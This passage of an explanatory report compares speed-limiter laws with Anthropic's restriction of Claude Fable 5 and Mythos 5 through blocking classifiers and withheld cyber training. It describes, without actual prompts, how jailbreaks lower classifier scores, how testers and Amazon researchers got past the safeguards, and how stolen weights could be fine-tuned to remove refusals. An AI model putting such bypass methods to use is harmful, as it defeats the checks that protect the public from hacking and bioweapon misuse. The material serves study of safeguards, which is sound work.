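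- Washington State's law takes effect in January 2029. It covers criminal offences that involve excessive speeding, and repeated violations if at least one was for excessive speeding. Drivers will be able to override the device three times a month.
- Illinois will start in January 2028 with drivers who commit two offences of reckless driving or aggravated speeding within 12 months. Illinois Lawyer Now explains that the state will suspend their licences until they join the programme, and will then give them a permit that is valid only in cars with the device.
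- New York's law covers the owner of any vehicle with 16 speed-camera violations in New York City's school zones within 12 months.

Georgia Governor Brian Kemp vetoed a bill in 2025 that would have let courts order limiters for people convicted of reckless stunt driving. He signed a different bill the next year.

Of these laws, only New York's relies on camera tickets. A camera identifies the car and not the driver, so the obligation falls on the owner. The New York State Senate's *Installation and operation of intelligent speed assistance devices* (2026) requires a device in every vehicle that person owns. The first order lasts 12 months, the second 24 and the third 36, and a fourth has no fixed end. Taxis, emergency vehicles, government vehicles and business vehicles that several workers share are exempt.

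The state law only authorises New York City to set up a programme, and the city has not yet done so. A City Council bill would start it on 26 May 2027, according to Sussman (2026) in *Super-Speeder Law Takes One Big Leap Forward*. In late November 2026, Kuntzman (2026) complained in *Cycle of Rage* that a majority of council members had still not signed on to the bill. On 7 December, Robbins (2026) reported in *Speaker Menin Gets Behind Effort to Rein in ‘Super Speeders’* that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, had since backed it.

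These laws share a weakness, which is that they rely on the owner to take the car to be fitted. New York owners who ignore the order face a fine of $1,500 to $2,500 and the suspension of the car's registration. Milder versions of these penalties have already failed with this group. The new ones may work better because a police officer or a camera can spot a car with a suspended registration, but cannot tell by looking at a driver that their licence is suspended. However, 32 per cent of the drivers with more than 16 tickets have out-of-state plates, according to Sussman, and New York cannot suspend a registration that another state issued. The city plans to include these drivers but has not worked out how to make them comply.

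### New York City's fleet trial

The city first put ISA in its own vehicles, starting with 50 in August 2022. Planetizen (2023) reported that hard braking fell by 36 per cent and that the vehicles kept to the limit 99 per cent of the time. By October 2024 the Department of Citywide Administrative Services, which manages the municipal fleet, had equipped 500 vehicles, including sedans, dump trucks and 50 school buses.

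The devices use satellite positioning and a map of speed limits, and drivers cannot switch them off. For most of the trial, they acted only when a vehicle was 11 mph over the posted limit, so a driver could drive at 36 mph in a 25 mph zone. A dashboard button lifted the cap for 15 seconds.

Yahoodik and colleagues, whose study the department sponsored, compared 270 vehicles with ISA to 270 without it. They matched most of the pairs by make, model and year, and many also by city agency. They used location and speed records from the 60 days before activation and the 60 days after. Traffic in New York often makes speeding impossible, so they counted only the time when a vehicle was travelling at 5 mph below the limit or faster, which was about 21 per cent of all driving time.

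The share of this time spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 64 per cent in the vehicles with ISA, from 3.17 to 1.14 per cent, and rose from 3.13 to 3.43 per cent in the vehicles without it. The reduction with ISA was about 50 per cent on roads with a 25 mph limit and 82 per cent on roads with a 50 mph limit. Some speeding remained because drivers used the override, coasted downhill or entered a slower zone at their old speed.

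The comparison vehicles make this good evidence that the device reduces severe speeding. The 99 per cent figure from the first pilot is much weaker evidence. It refers to the department's threshold, which was above the posted limit. In the larger trial, the vehicles with ISA stayed within the threshold for 99.74 per cent of their driving time in the city, but if traffic was similar before activation, they had already done so for about 99.3 per cent.

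The department also installed ISA in vehicles that had a history of speeding tickets or of alerts from the fleet's tracking system. Yahoodik and colleagues examined 130 of these vehicles for 30 days before and after activation, and found that severe speeding fell by 49 per cent. They call this result preliminary. The study had no comparison group, and vehicles chosen for a bad record tend to do somewhat better afterwards even without ISA. The same problem affects their finding that ISA helped most with the worst drivers. Severe speeding declined in 109 of the 115 vehicles with the worst records before activation, and in 89 of the 116 with the best.

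City employees are also easier to control than the people the new laws are meant for. The city owns the vehicles, tracks them and can discipline the drivers. A private owner with 16 tickets has more freedom to bypass the device and probably wants to more.

Despite its advantages as an employer, the city has expanded the programme slowly. In early 2023 the City of New York said it hoped to equip about 7,500 vehicles within three to four years. It reached 1,000 in June 2026 and now plans to have 3,000 by June 2029 (Kuntzman, 2026, *Mamdani Administration To Add More Speed Control Devices Inside City-Owned Cars*). About 7,000 of the fleet's 30,000 vehicles are suitable non-emergency cars and trucks. New fleet cars now come with ISA, so the remaining work is mostly on older ones.

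### Whether drivers keep the habit

Hawaii's transport department told the state senate that ISA could bring lasting changes in the behaviour of habitual speeders. The New York trial did not test this, because it included no period after the devices were removed, but its results suggest that the drivers' habits stayed the same. After activation, drivers spent no less time than before at speeds up to 11 mph over the limit, where the device did not act. Among vehicles with a history of speeding, that time rose slightly.

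If drivers had become more careful, they would probably have slowed down in this range too. It seems more likely that the device restrained people who still wanted to drive fast, and that many would speed again without it. New York's escalating installation periods make sense on that assumption, though the longer ones apply only after a driver offends again.

### European trials and the missing crash data

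London has the largest comparable programme. Transport for London has required a speed cap on all new buses since 2019, and by August 2024 about 4,500 buses, half the fleet, had one. Yahoodik and colleagues report results from two routes. In 20 mph zones, the share of time spent speeding fell from 14.9 to 1.0 per cent on one route and from 17.8 to 3.3 per cent on the other.

Researchers have run field trials of ISA in at least ten European countries. About 60 to 75 per cent of users in various trials said they would accept ISA in their own cars, according to a summary by the European Commission. These trials used systems that inform or support the driver, so they are weak evidence of whether drivers would accept a strict cap. Using ISA seems to make people like it more. In one small trial, 15 of 20 drivers became more favourable.

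The evidence on crashes is much weaker than the evidence on speed. Yahoodik and colleagues did not measure crashes, and their 270 vehicles over 60 days amount to only about 44 vehicle-years, far too few to detect a change in serious ones. The European figures they cite are forecasts:

- The EU-funded PROSPER project predicted 19 to 28 per cent fewer deaths if people bought ISA by choice, and 26 to 50 per cent fewer if governments required it. The ranges reflect differences between the six countries studied.
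- A Dutch study estimated that ISA could reduce deaths by 21 per cent and hospital admissions by 15 per cent.
- A British study estimated a 33 per cent reduction in crashes on 70 mph roads, and benefits worth 3.4 to 7.4 times the cost.

Slower impacts do less damage, so a speed cap would probably reduce deaths. But the forecasts depend on how many cars have ISA and how strongly it acts. PROSPER predicted larger benefits from the stronger forms, so the forecasts are a poor guide to what Europe will gain from a warning that drivers can switch off.

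The New York setting also did least where speeding is most dangerous to pedestrians. A fixed allowance of 11 mph lets vehicles travel at 31 mph in a 20 mph zone, which is 55 per cent over the limit. On a 50 mph road, the same allowance is only 22 per cent over. Yahoodik and colleagues suggest testing an allowance of 20 per cent everywhere, which would hold vehicles to 24 mph in the 20 mph zone.

### Wrong limits, emergencies and privacy

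ISA depends on correct information about speed limits, and in New York it sometimes used the wrong limit where roads were stacked or ran parallel. A vehicle on a fast road could receive the lower limit of the service road beside it. Staff corrected these errors by hand. European systems make similar errors, and the consumer group Which? lists signs on parallel roads, unofficial signs and out-of-date maps among the causes.

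Mistakes are especially troublesome where the speed limit changes. Carwow's *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don’t trust them* reports that Thatcham Research, a British testing group, examined these places and warned that repeated errors could lead drivers to switch ISA off. Official tests mainly measure accuracy over the distance travelled, so a system could score well on a long journey while getting many of the changes wrong.

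A wrong speed limit is annoying when the system only warns the driver, but more serious when it caps the car's speed, because the car can slow down in the middle of fast traffic. This risk is one of the main reasons to include an override, which drivers may also need in an emergency or to merge onto a highway. First responders' vehicles in New York are exempt from the cap, as was the police detail of Eric Adams, the mayor who launched the programme.

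Even a limiter that uses the correct limit can leave a driver going slower than other traffic, an objection OOIDA also raises about trucks. Keith Kerman, who runs the city's fleet, told Streetsblog NYC that the biggest challenge is that "you're going the speed limit and nobody else is". The city can relax the cap on some roads where traffic regularly exceeds the limit, such as the Brooklyn Bridge.

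The price is modest. Yahoodik and colleagues estimate that installation takes a few hours and costs hundreds of dollars per vehicle. Under New York's law, owners will pay for the device themselves unless their household income is at or below twice the federal poverty level, a threshold of $31,920 for a single adult. Illinois can also charge a permit fee of up to $30 a month.

A device that always knows where a car is could also be used to track it. EU rules forbid ISA systems from continuously recording or transmitting speeding incidents. New York's law limits the city to the data it strictly needs to check compliance, keeps this data out of other court cases and requires the city to destroy it when the order ends. These protections are sensible, but they may make it harder to catch drivers who misuse the override. A city fleet manager can see who misuses it and change the settings remotely.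 Whether the new programme may collect that information from private owners will depend on how the city interprets "compliance".

### Getting round the device

The easiest way to avoid a limiter is to drive another car. New York tries to prevent this by requiring limiters in all of an owner's vehicles, and the state can refuse to register a car if it believes the purpose is to evade the requirement. An owner can still borrow a friend's car. Illinois forbids this by making its permit valid only in cars with a limiter, but that rule again depends on the driver obeying it.

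Someone could also interfere with the device by jamming its satellite signal. Without the signal, the device falls back on either a preset top speed or no limit at all, depending on how the installer configured it. Smart Start, a company that plans to distribute ISA devices, asked Hawaii's legislators to define jamming as tampering and to treat a full minute above the limit as a violation. New York's law requires devices to resist tampering and to show evidence of attempts. It punishes a first offence with a fine of $1,500 to $2,500, a 12-month suspension of the registration and six more months with the device.

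Drivers can also lift the cap without tampering, by pressing an override button. They did so hundreds of times during the first New York pilot, according to Streetsblog NYC (2023). With 50 vehicles, that may be only a few times each, and Kerman said drivers rarely used the button once they had tried it out. But fleet drivers had little to gain from it. A car going 60 mph covers a quarter of a mile during a 15-second override, and the cap would barely restrict a determined speeder who could press the button without limit.

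The number of overrides therefore strongly affects whether these laws remove a capability or only discourage its use. If Washington State's three overrides a month each lasted 15 seconds, drivers would have 45 seconds of unrestricted driving a month. New York's law requires an override for traffic conditions, but the city has not decided how long it will last or how far over the limit it will let a car go. Strict limits on the override would make the programme much stronger than the EU's, but generous ones could leave New York with an expensive version of the EU's programme.

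### A hard cap on a few drivers or a soft one on everyone

The EU rule covers every new car but lets every driver switch the limiter off, while the US state laws take more control away from far fewer people. Estimates of how many drivers New York's law will cover range from 10,000 to 15,000 a year.

Vehicles with 16 or more violations in a year are twice as likely to be in a crash that kills or seriously injures someone, according to Families for Safe Streets. This justifies treating their drivers more strictly, but such a programme can achieve little alone, because 15,000 cars with double the usual risk cannot account for most of the serious crashes in a city of more than eight million people.

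A soft measure, such as a warning, may help the many drivers who speed because they have not noticed the limit, but it is least likely to work on those who speed on purpose. In Nevada, a driver with a history of speeding ran a red light at 103 mph, and nine people died in the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board responded by recommending intelligent speed assistance in all new vehicles and said a warning system would be enough, but a warning would probably have made no difference to that driver.

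The public is less opposed to caps than the European compromise might suggest. In an IIHS survey of 1,802 US drivers, which Yahoodik and colleagues summarise, 64 per cent found a system that warns of speeding acceptable and 52 per cent accepted one that prevents it. Frequent speeders were less willing. Politicians have still been cautious about measures that apply to all drivers. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill to require warnings in all new cars from 2030, but the governor vetoed it.

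The two approaches work better together. A warning or pedal resistance that turns on with the engine suits the general public, because it barely affects careful drivers and does little harm when it has the wrong speed limit. A cap with few overrides suits people whose records show that they ignore warnings and fines. AI companies can instead loosen restrictions for users they have vetted. In either case, someone has to identify the right people and stop them from switching to another car or account.

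*Intelligent Speed Assistance* (2026), a guide from the association of US state highway safety offices (GHSA), recommends speed limiters for fleet drivers and newly licensed teenagers as well as repeat offenders. A company or parent who owns the car can install one without a court order, and the driver has no right to remove it.

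## One model with and without blocking classifiers: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one language model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and its classifiers stopped it from answering many questions about computer security, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 ran without the security classifiers, and only organisations that Anthropic had vetted could use it. Both products have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with them. They are an unusually clear case of restricting a model's behaviour without removing its capabilities, because they differ only in the software around the model and in who may use it.

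In April Anthropic had offered an earlier model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of companies that defend important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It considered the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release publicly. With Fable 5 it tried to sell the model's other abilities, such as programming, office work and research, while blocking access to the dangerous ones.

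### What the classifiers limit

When a classifier detects a forbidden request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A Fable 5 user therefore loses only the difference in ability between the two models, which varies widely by task. Mythos 5 reproduced known vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) from descriptions in 83.8 per cent of cases, and Opus 4.8 did so in 78.1 per cent. The gap was far wider for writing exploits, which are programs that use such flaws. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4 per cent of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 per cent.

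Both models ran without safeguards in those tests. Opus 4.8 has its own classifiers, which cut its success rate at reproducing known vulnerabilities to 1 per cent, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic's new model is Mythos on a leash*.

Anthropic listed three areas that Fable 5's new classifiers cover:

- Cybersecurity, including exploits and the other steps of an attack, such as moving from one computer in a network to the next.
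- Biology and chemistry. Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons, but Fable 5 passed most requests in these subjects to Opus 4.8.
- Distillation (training another model on Fable 5's answers), since the copy would have the abilities without the safeguards.

The system card adds a fourth area, help with building frontier AI models. Anthropic says it does not want to speed up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards. The classifiers for distillation and AI development also protect Anthropic's business, so they are weaker evidence than the other two of what it considers dangerous.

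SecurityBrief UK reported in August that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5 blocks prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing (attacking a client's system, with permission, to find its weaknesses). The other two groups are low-risk dual use and benign use.

### From a request to a weaker model

The cybersecurity check has two stages. First, a small program called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity as the model works on each request. The probe passes anything suspicious to the second stage, a separate language model that Anthropic has trained as a classifier. Whether the conversation is blocked depends on both results.

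To train the classifier, Anthropic collected examples of harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble jailbreaks. It then repeatedly added new attacks from AI systems it had assigned to break the safeguards. It focused mostly on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, since these make large-scale abuse possible.

The classifiers can block a task well after it has started. On ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. A single step of an attack can look like ordinary programming, but the security company 10a Labs, which spent about 20 hours trying to get past the classifiers, found that they detected the wider attack once enough of its pieces had appeared together.

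Users of Anthropic's own apps see a notice that Opus 4.8 has taken over. Developers who connect their software directly to the model get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen to use the fallback.

### The safety margin

A classifier can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one (a false positive). Anthropic deliberately accepted many false positives by blocking requests that were probably harmless, an approach it calls a "safety margin".

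Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100, with higher scores for requests that look more dangerous, and blocks any request that scores at or above a threshold. Suppose also that someone finds a wording that lowers any request's score by 30 points, to a minimum of 0.

| Request | Normal score | Disguised score |
|---|---|---|
| Explain what a firewall does | 5 | 0 |
| Fix the crash in this program | 35 | 5 |
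| Find the security flaws in this program | 55 | 25 |
| Write an attack that uses this flaw | 90 | 60 |

With a threshold of 70, the classifier blocks only the undisguised attack. The disguised attack scores 60 and gets through. Lowering the threshold to 30 blocks both versions of the attack, but it also blocks an honest programmer who wants to fix a crash. If requests that could serve either attack or defence start at about 50, the scores from 30 to 50 are the safety margin.

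At the lower threshold, the disguise still lets through the requests to fix a crash and to find flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this sort of bypass minor, because it reaches the margin, or sometimes ambiguous requests, but not clearly harmful ones. A disguise that lowered every score by 65 points would let everything through, including the attack. It would be a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Real jailbreaks lower scores less evenly than in this example, and many work on only one task.

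Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much larger than any earlier model's so that it could release the model sooner. The alternative was to hold the whole model back until the classifiers were more precise, which Anthropic later said would have taken weeks or months.

At launch, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but the burden fell unevenly. A virologist would run into them constantly, while most people who use an AI model to write letters or summarise reports would never notice them. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that the launch brought a swift backlash over the rerouting of questions on biology, chemistry and security.

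### How the classifiers held up in testing

Anthropic announced that an outside bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The system card shows that nearly all this effort went into a public competition to attack Opus 4.8, protected by a similar set of safeguards, rather than Fable 5. Participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one of the simpler tasks. A private competition on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, none successful.

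Participants could not automate their attacks through direct access to the model or rewind a conversation after a block. A determined criminal might be able to do both. Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind, and had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short hacking task. It succeeded on 5 per cent of tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57 per cent with Opus 4.8 and 73 per cent with the older Opus 4.7, each with its normal safeguards.

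The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got further than the bounty hunters. Within a few hours, its testers developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they extended it to agent tasks, where it sometimes allowed several harmful steps in a row. They could not reliably get the model to finish a long attack, but they were still improving the method when Fable 5 launched. AISI cautioned that the time it took does not measure the strength of the safeguards, because its testers had to adapt their methods to a new kind of task.

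Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single questions. But AISI needed only hours to get answers to questions of this kind, so a test with known jailbreaks is weak evidence of how well a model will resist experts who invent new ones.

Trajectory Labs, a testing company, came closest to a serious result. It used Opus 4.8, with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. It had developed the method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the final version. This fits what Anthropic expected, which was that the classifiers would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts but would not hold for ever.

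Days of expert work is a real improvement. Computer Weekly reported that AISI had earlier found a way past every system it tested, although the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models. But a government or a rich criminal group can easily spare days of expert work. Anthropic therefore adds other defences, so the classifiers only have to slow attackers down enough for Anthropic to notice them. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, looks for patterns of misuse afterwards and keeps all customer traffic for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks.

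### The suspension of June 2026

Fable 5 was on sale for three days before the US government intervened. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on 11 June. At least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

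Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both products down and would not describe the threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter placing both products under export controls. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone that evening.

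The government allowed Mythos 5 back first. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had cleared it for "certain trusted partners", citing significant progress in addressing the risks. The government lifted the controls on both products on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

It returned with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming and debugging, so the fix inconvenienced programmers, few of whom can have had any interest in the bypass.

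The return was conditional. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and address them, according to DW. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that it had also agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, and that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic maintained that the bypass had reached only the safety margin. In its tests, weaker models including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but other researchers could check it because they had access to the models it named.

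The government gave more than one reason for its order. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials speaking anonymously complained more about Anthropic's attitude. One source told Axios that the company had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. Another official, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed the company's "recklessness" and said the dispute had damaged trust.

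Many security experts sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the response "seems way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked the kinds of question that defenders normally ask. Alex Stamos, formerly head of security at Facebook, organized an open letter against the controls, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that the order took the best models away from defenders while attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

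Stamos also argued that Fable 5 could only demonstrate a flaw, while Mythos 5 could turn the demonstration into a fully automatic attack, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). This was a fair description of the products as Anthropic sold them, but both used the same model, so a sufficiently powerful jailbreak could give a Fable 5 user the capabilities of Mythos 5.

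The best argument for the government's alarm is that Anthropic had restricted the ability instead of removing it, so with every bypass it was unclear how much further the same technique might go. AISI's progress from single questions to agent tasks shows that a narrow jailbreak can be extended.

It is a good reason to investigate quickly and demand a fix, but a much weaker reason to ban foreigners from using a product over a bypass that, on the available evidence, gave people nothing they could not get from other models. The order also did not fit the risk named in the letter very well. Anthropic was already blocking users in hostile countries, and the order extended the block to people from allied countries and foreigners living in the United States.

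The legal basis was uncertain too. The Commerce Department had never used this power, and export lawyers doubted that it covered software people use remotely. The head of the department's export bureau told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Part of the problem was that there was no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They propose scoring a jailbreak on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on the first point.

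Anthropic's later decisions support its view that most of the behaviour in Amazon's report was not very dangerous. In September it released a successor, Fable 5.1, that lets the public look for software vulnerabilities but still blocks writing exploits for them. The government had therefore shut down the earlier product largely over behaviour that Anthropic openly allowed three months later. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the security classifiers intervene about 60 per cent less often per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

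### Biology after the August revision

Biology was harder to unblock, because useful and dangerous requests are often the same. Scientists have to grow a germ to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives both examples to explain why the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked.

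One of Anthropic's safety tests indicates how much useful work this blocking prevented. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists. With the unrestricted model's help, two of the three non-specialist pairs outperformed all the specialist pairs. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

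Six pairs are too few for a firm conclusion about specialists and non-specialists. But if the time saving is even roughly right, blocked biologists were losing a lot of time. The same result alarmed Anthropic, because someone designing a weapon might save as much time.

On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. The company first rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that distinguish allowed from blocked content, so that it described harmless uses in detail. After experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes, Anthropic produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent.

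People could now ask Fable 5 to explain laboratory results, symptoms and school biology, and doctors could use it for more of their clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the revision changed very little for a scientist developing an antiviral drug. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The 85 per cent therefore mostly reflects questions from patients, students and doctors, which were the easiest to recognise as safe.

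Blocked biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5, a newer model that the company considers less capable in biology than Fable 5.

### Vetted access

A better classifier cannot fully solve the scientist's problem, because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme can send identical requests about a virus. Anthropic therefore checks who is asking, through the Cyber Verification Program for security teams and the Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists.

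Each scheme lifts only the restrictions that would block its members' work. A biologist in the life sciences scheme can use the model for professional biology research, but all other safeguards stay on. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its own models with strong hacking skills, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

Vetting users takes much longer than changing a classifier. Anthropic promised biologists access within weeks of the June launch, but by September it had enrolled only the first participants in the life sciences scheme, in partnership with the US government. Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 for vetted users, was then available only to a set of US organisations, so a university laboratory in Brazil could not use it, however harmless its work.

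According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are again one model offered as two products, and security teams and life scientists can apply to use Mythos 5.2.

Because the two products share a model, comparing their scores gives a rough idea of how much the classifiers reduce performance on ordinary work. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent. The current pair scored 74.6 and 75.3 per cent on a test of scientific computing. These losses are small for most users, but the scores do not measure the loss to someone who works entirely in a blocked subject.

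### What the strategy buys and what it depends on

Anthropic's changes to its classifiers in 2026 show how flexible a restriction can be. It tightened the security classifiers in June, loosened the biology ones in August, and loosened the security ones in September with the release of Fable 5.1. It did not have to retrain Fable 5 to make the first two changes. It can also set different limits for different users.

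This flexibility takes constant work. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the security safeguards by moving staff from other teams. After the suspension, it set up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock and a program for outside researchers to submit them. Each new model also needs its own probes, because they read a particular model's internal activity.

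The 30-day rule also disadvantages customers. Many businesses had used Claude under agreements that Anthropic would keep none of their data, and the rule ended this for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic has since offered eligible customers an exemption while it introduces a system that keeps the records on the customer's own servers.

The strategy also requires Anthropic to keep the weights secret, since anyone who had them could run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic concedes in its system card that a determined attempt by a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unrestricted biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. The company does not think such states currently prioritise this.

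How hard it is for an outsider to restore the blocked abilities depends on whether they use the public product or stolen weights. Through the public product, it takes at least several days of expert work to find a jailbreak, which may work for only one task and which Anthropic may soon detect and block. Stolen weights come without the classifiers, and the thief could remove the refusals with a small amount of fine-tuning. To guard against misuse of stolen weights, a developer has to weaken the abilities in the weights themselves, for instance by withholding training in a dangerous skill, as Anthropic did with Opus 5, or by confining the knowledge to parts of the model that it can delete.

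## Withholding training in one skill: Claude Opus 5 and cybersecurity

A developer can also keep a dangerous skill weak by not teaching it. After pretraining, a model improves at programming by practising on many tasks and receiving rewards for success, and the developer chooses the tasks. Anthropic left hacking tasks out of this training for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July 2026.

Withholding training in cybersecurity falls short of removing the capability, because the model can still learn hacking from pretraining data and from its training in programming. It also differs from a behavioural restriction, because any resulting weakness at hacking is in the model itself and remains when every classifier is off.

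### From reducing the skill to not training it

Before withholding cybersecurity training from Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tried to weaken an earlier model's cyber capabilities. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic said it had experimented during training with "efforts to differentially reduce" these capabilities, which means weakening them while preserving the model's others. It did not explain the method in the announcement or say how well it had worked. A writer for ITPro could not remember another developer trying to weaken one of its own frontier models.

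Opus 4.7 solved 48.6 per cent of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks, according to gentic.news, compared with 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview and 52.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These outside results do not show whether the experiment lowered Opus 4.7's score either, because that would require testing a version of the model trained without the experiment.

Anthropic described a simpler policy for its next two models, Opus 4.8 in May and Opus 5 in July. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company had "intentionally avoided" training either of them on cyber tasks. Opus 5 still became much better at such tasks, which Anthropic attributed to the model's greater general ability.

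### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Suppose a program sets aside room in memory for 100 characters and then copies in 200. The extra characters overwrite whatever was stored next to that space, and usually the program just crashes. Someone who notices this has found a vulnerability. To exploit it, an attacker has to control what gets overwritten precisely enough to make the program carry out the attacker's instructions, and get past defences designed to prevent that.

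Anthropic measures both abilities with a test based on OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds open-source programs unusual inputs to see what makes them crash. The model gets one of about 830 entry points from 228 software projects, with no hint about where a flaw might be. It scores 0.2 for causing a crash that involves a memory error, more for each further degree of control over the program's memory, and 1.0 for controlling what the program does next.

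Opus 5 scored above zero on 79.4 per cent of the targets and Mythos 5 on 80 per cent, or roughly 660 targets each. But Opus 5 reached the full score, a complete exploit, on only 4 targets and Mythos 5 on only 13, about 0.5 and 1.6 per cent of all targets. If the models were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in twenty, so the result needs support from other tests.

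The near-tie in finding flaws is based on far more cases, but it may exist partly because the remaining fifth of the targets are very hard. Even a model much better at finding flaws would then score only a little higher.

### Results on the other tests

The Anthropic system card for Opus 5 covers several other tests. Anthropic turned the safeguards off for all the results in this table.

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
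|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: flaw found | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits, about 830 targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: complete exploits, 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits, 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The Firefox test gives the clearest evidence that Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 at exploitation. Anthropic supplies crashes that an earlier model found in the browser, and the model being tested has to turn one into a working exploit. Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 218 attempts and Mythos 5 in 225, but Opus 5 finished 60 per cent of the exploits it had begun, compared with 98 per cent for Mythos 5.

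Anthropic concludes from this that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities. The test can't show that, because the model receives the crashes at the start. It does suggest that Opus 5's weakness is in the later steps of an exploit.

ExploitBench, the test on Chrome, splits the work into 16 steps and uses 41 known vulnerabilities. Opus 5 completed an average of 10.14 steps and Mythos 5 an average of 10.80, a difference of 6 per cent. The gap in complete exploits was wider, at 25 per cent. These averages come from runs in which a model that stopped early was automatically prompted to keep trying. Without that prompt, Opus 5 averaged 9.62 steps.

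ExploitGym is broader, with 869 real vulnerabilities in open-source programs, Chrome and the Linux operating system. For each vulnerability, the model receives the source code and an input that triggers it, and must exploit it to read a secret file. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when each had two hours per task but fell further behind when they had six. Each model judged whether its own successful exploits had used the intended vulnerability, which makes the comparison less reliable.

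CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests models on complete attacks with several stages, in environments that include monitoring software and simulated employees. Anthropic ran nine of its challenges, and Opus 5 again scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

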